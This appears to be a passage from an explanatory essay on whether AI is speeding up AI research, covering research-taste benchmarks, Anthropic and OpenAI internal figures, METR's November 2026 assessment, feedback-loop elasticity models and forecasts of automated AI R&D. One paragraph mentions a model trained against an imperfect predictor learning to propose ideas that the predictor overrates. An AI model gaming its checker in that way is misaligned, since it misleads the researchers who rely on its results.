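Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a given result. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

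Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to look for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. It found no idea with a component that was new to the literature, but it found none in the human experts' submissions either. Most of the experts' submissions combined known techniques, as the better models' submissions did. The tasks may not have required invention, so the result leaves open whether AI can invent when it has to.

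All eight tasks came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and it may overstate the model's disadvantage relative to people, because the experts had worked with the score visible. Without the score, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, whereas the older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Better models may therefore be able to build better tests as well as propose better ideas. However, Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real, whereas the best human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that.

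Researchers have begun to train models to have better ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that automatically tests a model's ideas for training language models. It could run most of them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, with two Claude models on one task, the code ran for over 90% of ideas, whether or not the ideas worked. When Si and colleagues used the results to guide a search for better ideas, progress usually levelled off early. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful ideas. This improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on simple ideas.

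It is hard to train research taste directly, because a model can raise its hit rate by proposing only safe, minor changes. Rewarding the size of the best success might help, but large successes are rare and provide few examples to learn from.

Running real experiments is also an expensive way to train a model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models to predict which of two ideas did better on a benchmark, using 11,488 pairs with known results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a research model on predicted experimental results, which reduces the number of real experiments needed. Such a predictor is another imperfect checker, so a model trained against it may learn to propose ideas that the predictor overrates.

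How well this works will depend on how accurate the predictions become. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tasks. The baseline was to guess that each score would equal the previous one in the same run, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's accuracy and that limit. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about 2030, though only for small experiments with clear scores.

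## Measurements at AI companies and what forecasters conclude

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much their current models help build the next ones. Anthropic's figures come from its system cards (the technical reports it releases with new models), a September post on the pace of AI development, and *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by its employees Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

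| What Anthropic measured | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Carrying out ideas |
| Merged code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Carrying out ideas |
| Speed-up of a training program that Claude optimises | From about 3 times to about 52 times over successive models | Efficiency |
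| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | About 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly carrying out ideas |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Choosing ideas |
| Share of research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Both |

Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared software. The amount merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

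The staff estimates are even weaker. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's research has also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

The row on research decisions is the most relevant to the objection about bad ideas. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the best evidence for acceleration because it suggests that Claude has gone from matching people to doing somewhat better. But a win rate doesn't measure how much each decision mattered, so a model could do better than people on most routine choices and still miss the rare idea that matters more than all of them combined.

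"Leads" also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and people still supervised the work. Naam points out that on Anthropic's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and decide what to research, so the claim is mainly about carrying out ideas. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

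OpenAI's models also fail at some short tasks. Naam reports from OpenAI's data that they succeeded without help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and the July figure was similar.

A flat success rate could hide some improvement, because researchers choose the tasks and may give the models harder or vaguer work as they get better. The figures are still a useful check on benchmarks, which usually have clearer goals. METR's *Notes* describe a similar gap in ordinary programming, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

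### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast the company's models are improving. METR tried to measure that in its assessment of 5 November 2026. It spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

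Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models and dated each from the day most employees could use it. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

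That interval is too narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models or the method of analysis. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also calls an important limitation. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

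METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

If training compute kept growing at its old rate, everything else must have sped up by more than the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, while the compute in training runs grows 4 to 5 times. On that basis, about 40% of past progress came from algorithms and 60% from compute. If the total rate of progress rises from 100 to 190 while compute's share stays at 60, the rest must rise from 40 to 130, more than tripling. This calculation is rough, because benchmark scores depend on more than these two inputs.

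In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. As in the 1998 argument, faster testing could more than make up for a lower hit rate. METR's public results do not include hit rates, so they cannot show whether this happened.

Outsiders also can't check much of the rest. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR quotes the company as saying that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company analysis within weeks.

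The redactions matter most for the question of diminishing returns. METR did not see evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in its final view. Readers cannot check this assessment because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

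### Does METR contradict Anthropic's system card?

In September, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Six weeks after the card, METR estimated the pace at about double.

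The two findings are compatible, because METR's figure includes every cause of the acceleration and the card's covers only AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given a total of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

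Accounts differ on how close AI had already come to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

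METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Estimates this uncertain can't reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, though a policy with a threshold at 2 treats them differently.

### Why faster tasks don't mean equally fast progress

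In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, overall progress might only have doubled.

Suppose one round of improvement takes 100 days, of which people spend 50 working and 50 waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes their work 4 times as fast, the round takes 62.5 days and progress is 1.6 times as fast. If it makes their work 12 times as fast, the round takes about 54 days, and progress is 1.85 times as fast. Even instant work would only double the pace. (The split is invented, and people can also use the time they save to plan better experiments.)

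The 52-fold speed-up of a training program shows how much faster Claude can make one small program with a clear score, which is even further from a measure of overall progress. Experts have already tuned the programs that train leading models, so less waste remains, and each program is only part of the training process. AlphaEvolve's much faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

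Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieves. For example, suppose a researcher spends a third of their time coding, and continues to do so as coding gets faster. In a standard economic model, 8 times as much code then multiplies their total output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. The gain is greater if coding takes up a larger share of their time to begin with.

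This argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when Claude writes most of the code. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even if each researcher gets more done, the company's output may not rise as much, because researchers may have to compete for the same chips.

### Multiplying around the loop

Even an accurate measure of current acceleration would not show whether the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic keeps adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues try to work this out by following one improvement around the loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms.

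Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for each 1% change in the input. To find the strength of the whole loop, they multiply the elasticities. If a 1% improvement led to a 0.8% increase at one step and each 1% of that led to 0.5% at the next, the two steps together would pass on 0.4%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product for the full loop is above 1. They write the condition as:

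return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the number *r* from the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from Epoch's data on compute and ECI scores, which means each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.

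Nobody has measured the middle term well. Given the other two values, it must be above about 0.15 for the loop to sustain itself, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the Mythos Preview system card, each point added about 9%. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

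A loop of that strength would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback (1 / (1 − 0.56)), provided the numbers of people and chips kept growing steadily. If that growth stopped, progress would slow down. METR's finding of roughly doubled progress is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the loop is weaker than estimated. But the average gain over 16 points may be lower than the recent gain per point. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight points and to 4 times that level over the next eight, each of the later points added about 13%, which is much closer to the threshold.

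The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year when all parts of model-building are included. Using 10 instead of 3 raises the return to research to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed, which would mean that each unit of effort achieved less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

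The quality of ideas affects the first two terms of this calculation. The first, the return to research, falls if good ideas become harder to find, and the second depends on whether more capable AI chooses and tests ideas better. Neither term separates the effect of writing code faster from the effect of having better ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration might be "narrow". AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms on tasks with clear scores, while its ability to do other valuable work grew much more slowly. METR's finding has the same limitation, since it covers only well-specified tasks. A METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

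### Naam's estimate and his choice of axes

Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger (1 divided by 0.56).

Under their equation, Naam's claim that the loop falls short by a factor of 5 to 10 would mean that AI multiplied research productivity by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 ECI points, instead of by 4. That is a reasonable guess for someone who distrusts staff surveys. But METR's estimate implies that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the gain in research productivity may be larger, because part of that progress comes from compute. If METR is right, Naam's figure is probably too pessimistic for Anthropic. Naam wrote in September, before METR published, and said that he could be wrong and that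 better data were needed.

Naam bases his case partly on a chart of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. The length is about 11 hours in the *AI 2027* forecast for July 2026, about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when extrapolated from benchmark scores, and about 15 minutes on OpenAI's research tasks. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks or forecasts suggest, though he acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like.

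The choice of 80% strongly affects the size of this gap. OpenAI's models completed 86% of the shortest tasks without help, so a small change in reliability around that level can change the horizon a lot. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a chart drawn at 50% would show a much longer horizon for the same models. The gap would also shrink if researchers counted a task as a success when it needed only a brief correction, which is often how people use these systems. For fully autonomous research, however, Naam's stricter standard is the right one, because a long series of tasks fails if any one of them does. A system that succeeds at each of ten tasks 80% of the time completes all ten only 11% of the time.

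Any chart that uses ECI points to show diminishing returns has another problem. Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam also uses, is that five extra points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If models gain five points every six months, their progress is a straight line on a chart of ECI points but an exponential curve on a chart of task length. If each point takes more compute than the last, returns appear to diminish on the first chart, but the same models may show constant or even increasing returns on the second.

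So the shape of such a curve cannot show whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring capability on the same scale in both steps that involve it. Changing the scale then raises one elasticity and lowers the other, but their product stays the same.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are already improving themselves, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more effort it wastes on repetition.

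Lambert's argument depends mainly on the assumption that more AI labour will not supply better research judgement. Similar models propose similar solutions, so each added agent contributes less. The intuition of a few top researchers and the time that experiments take then ultimately limit progress. Lambert says many researchers could find work for 3 or 4 AI agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day, and he expects the models to face the same problem soon.

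Lambert also thinks AI can automate only a narrow part of research. An agent can improve a single test score, as Karpathy's did, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance.

METR's results are compatible with this view. Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, as AI automated engineering and companies picked the easy gains, and a temporary doubling fits that account as well as it fits the start of an explosion. His assumption about judgement looks weaker. On Anthropic's measure, Claude went from matching people's research decisions to beating them in under a year, and the *TasteVal* experiments showed rapid gains in experimental design. But both tests cover fairly small decisions, and neither measures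 whether AI can find the next major method, which is what Lambert doubts.

### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its forecasts rely on AI's research taste improving quickly, which is almost the opposite of Lambert's assumption. According to Naam, the group thinks events are following its *AI 2027* scenario more closely than even it expected. thezvi adds that the acceleration METR found came several months earlier than in the scenario. That supports the group's forecast of research speed at this stage, in which AI mostly helps with coding and experiments. It gives much weaker support to the forecast for later stages, which depends on AI's taste improving beyond the human range.

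The dates are sensitive to how the model works. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler version with eight parameters, and METR's *Notes* report that it predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. On this trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If Claude took over the easiest research first, as the apple-picking model would suggest, the trend should slow before Claude does nearly all the research. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously.

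In September, Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others in a paper on the pace of AI. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. This depends on progress continuing as tasks get longer and no longer have clear scores. A project that takes months involves repeatedly deciding which results to trust and which ideas to drop, and the agents in the two unpublished NeurIPS projects failed at these decisions. The extrapolation could hold if AI gets better at making them as it becomes able to work for longer. Otherwise, AI may be able to work for months without producing good research.

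Larger panels have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025, in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, gave 8%. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic got a good part of the way to such a tripling in about a year, but METR measured benchmark scores at one company, not effective compute.

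The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute also said recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

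These dates do not come from a model of self-improvement, so they do not show how quickly the panel thinks ideas will get harder to find. The gap between them and the shorter forecasts is probably due in part to the definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could therefore expect AI to take over most AI research by 2030 and still choose a much later date, if they thought gains on work with clear scores would spread slowly to everything else.
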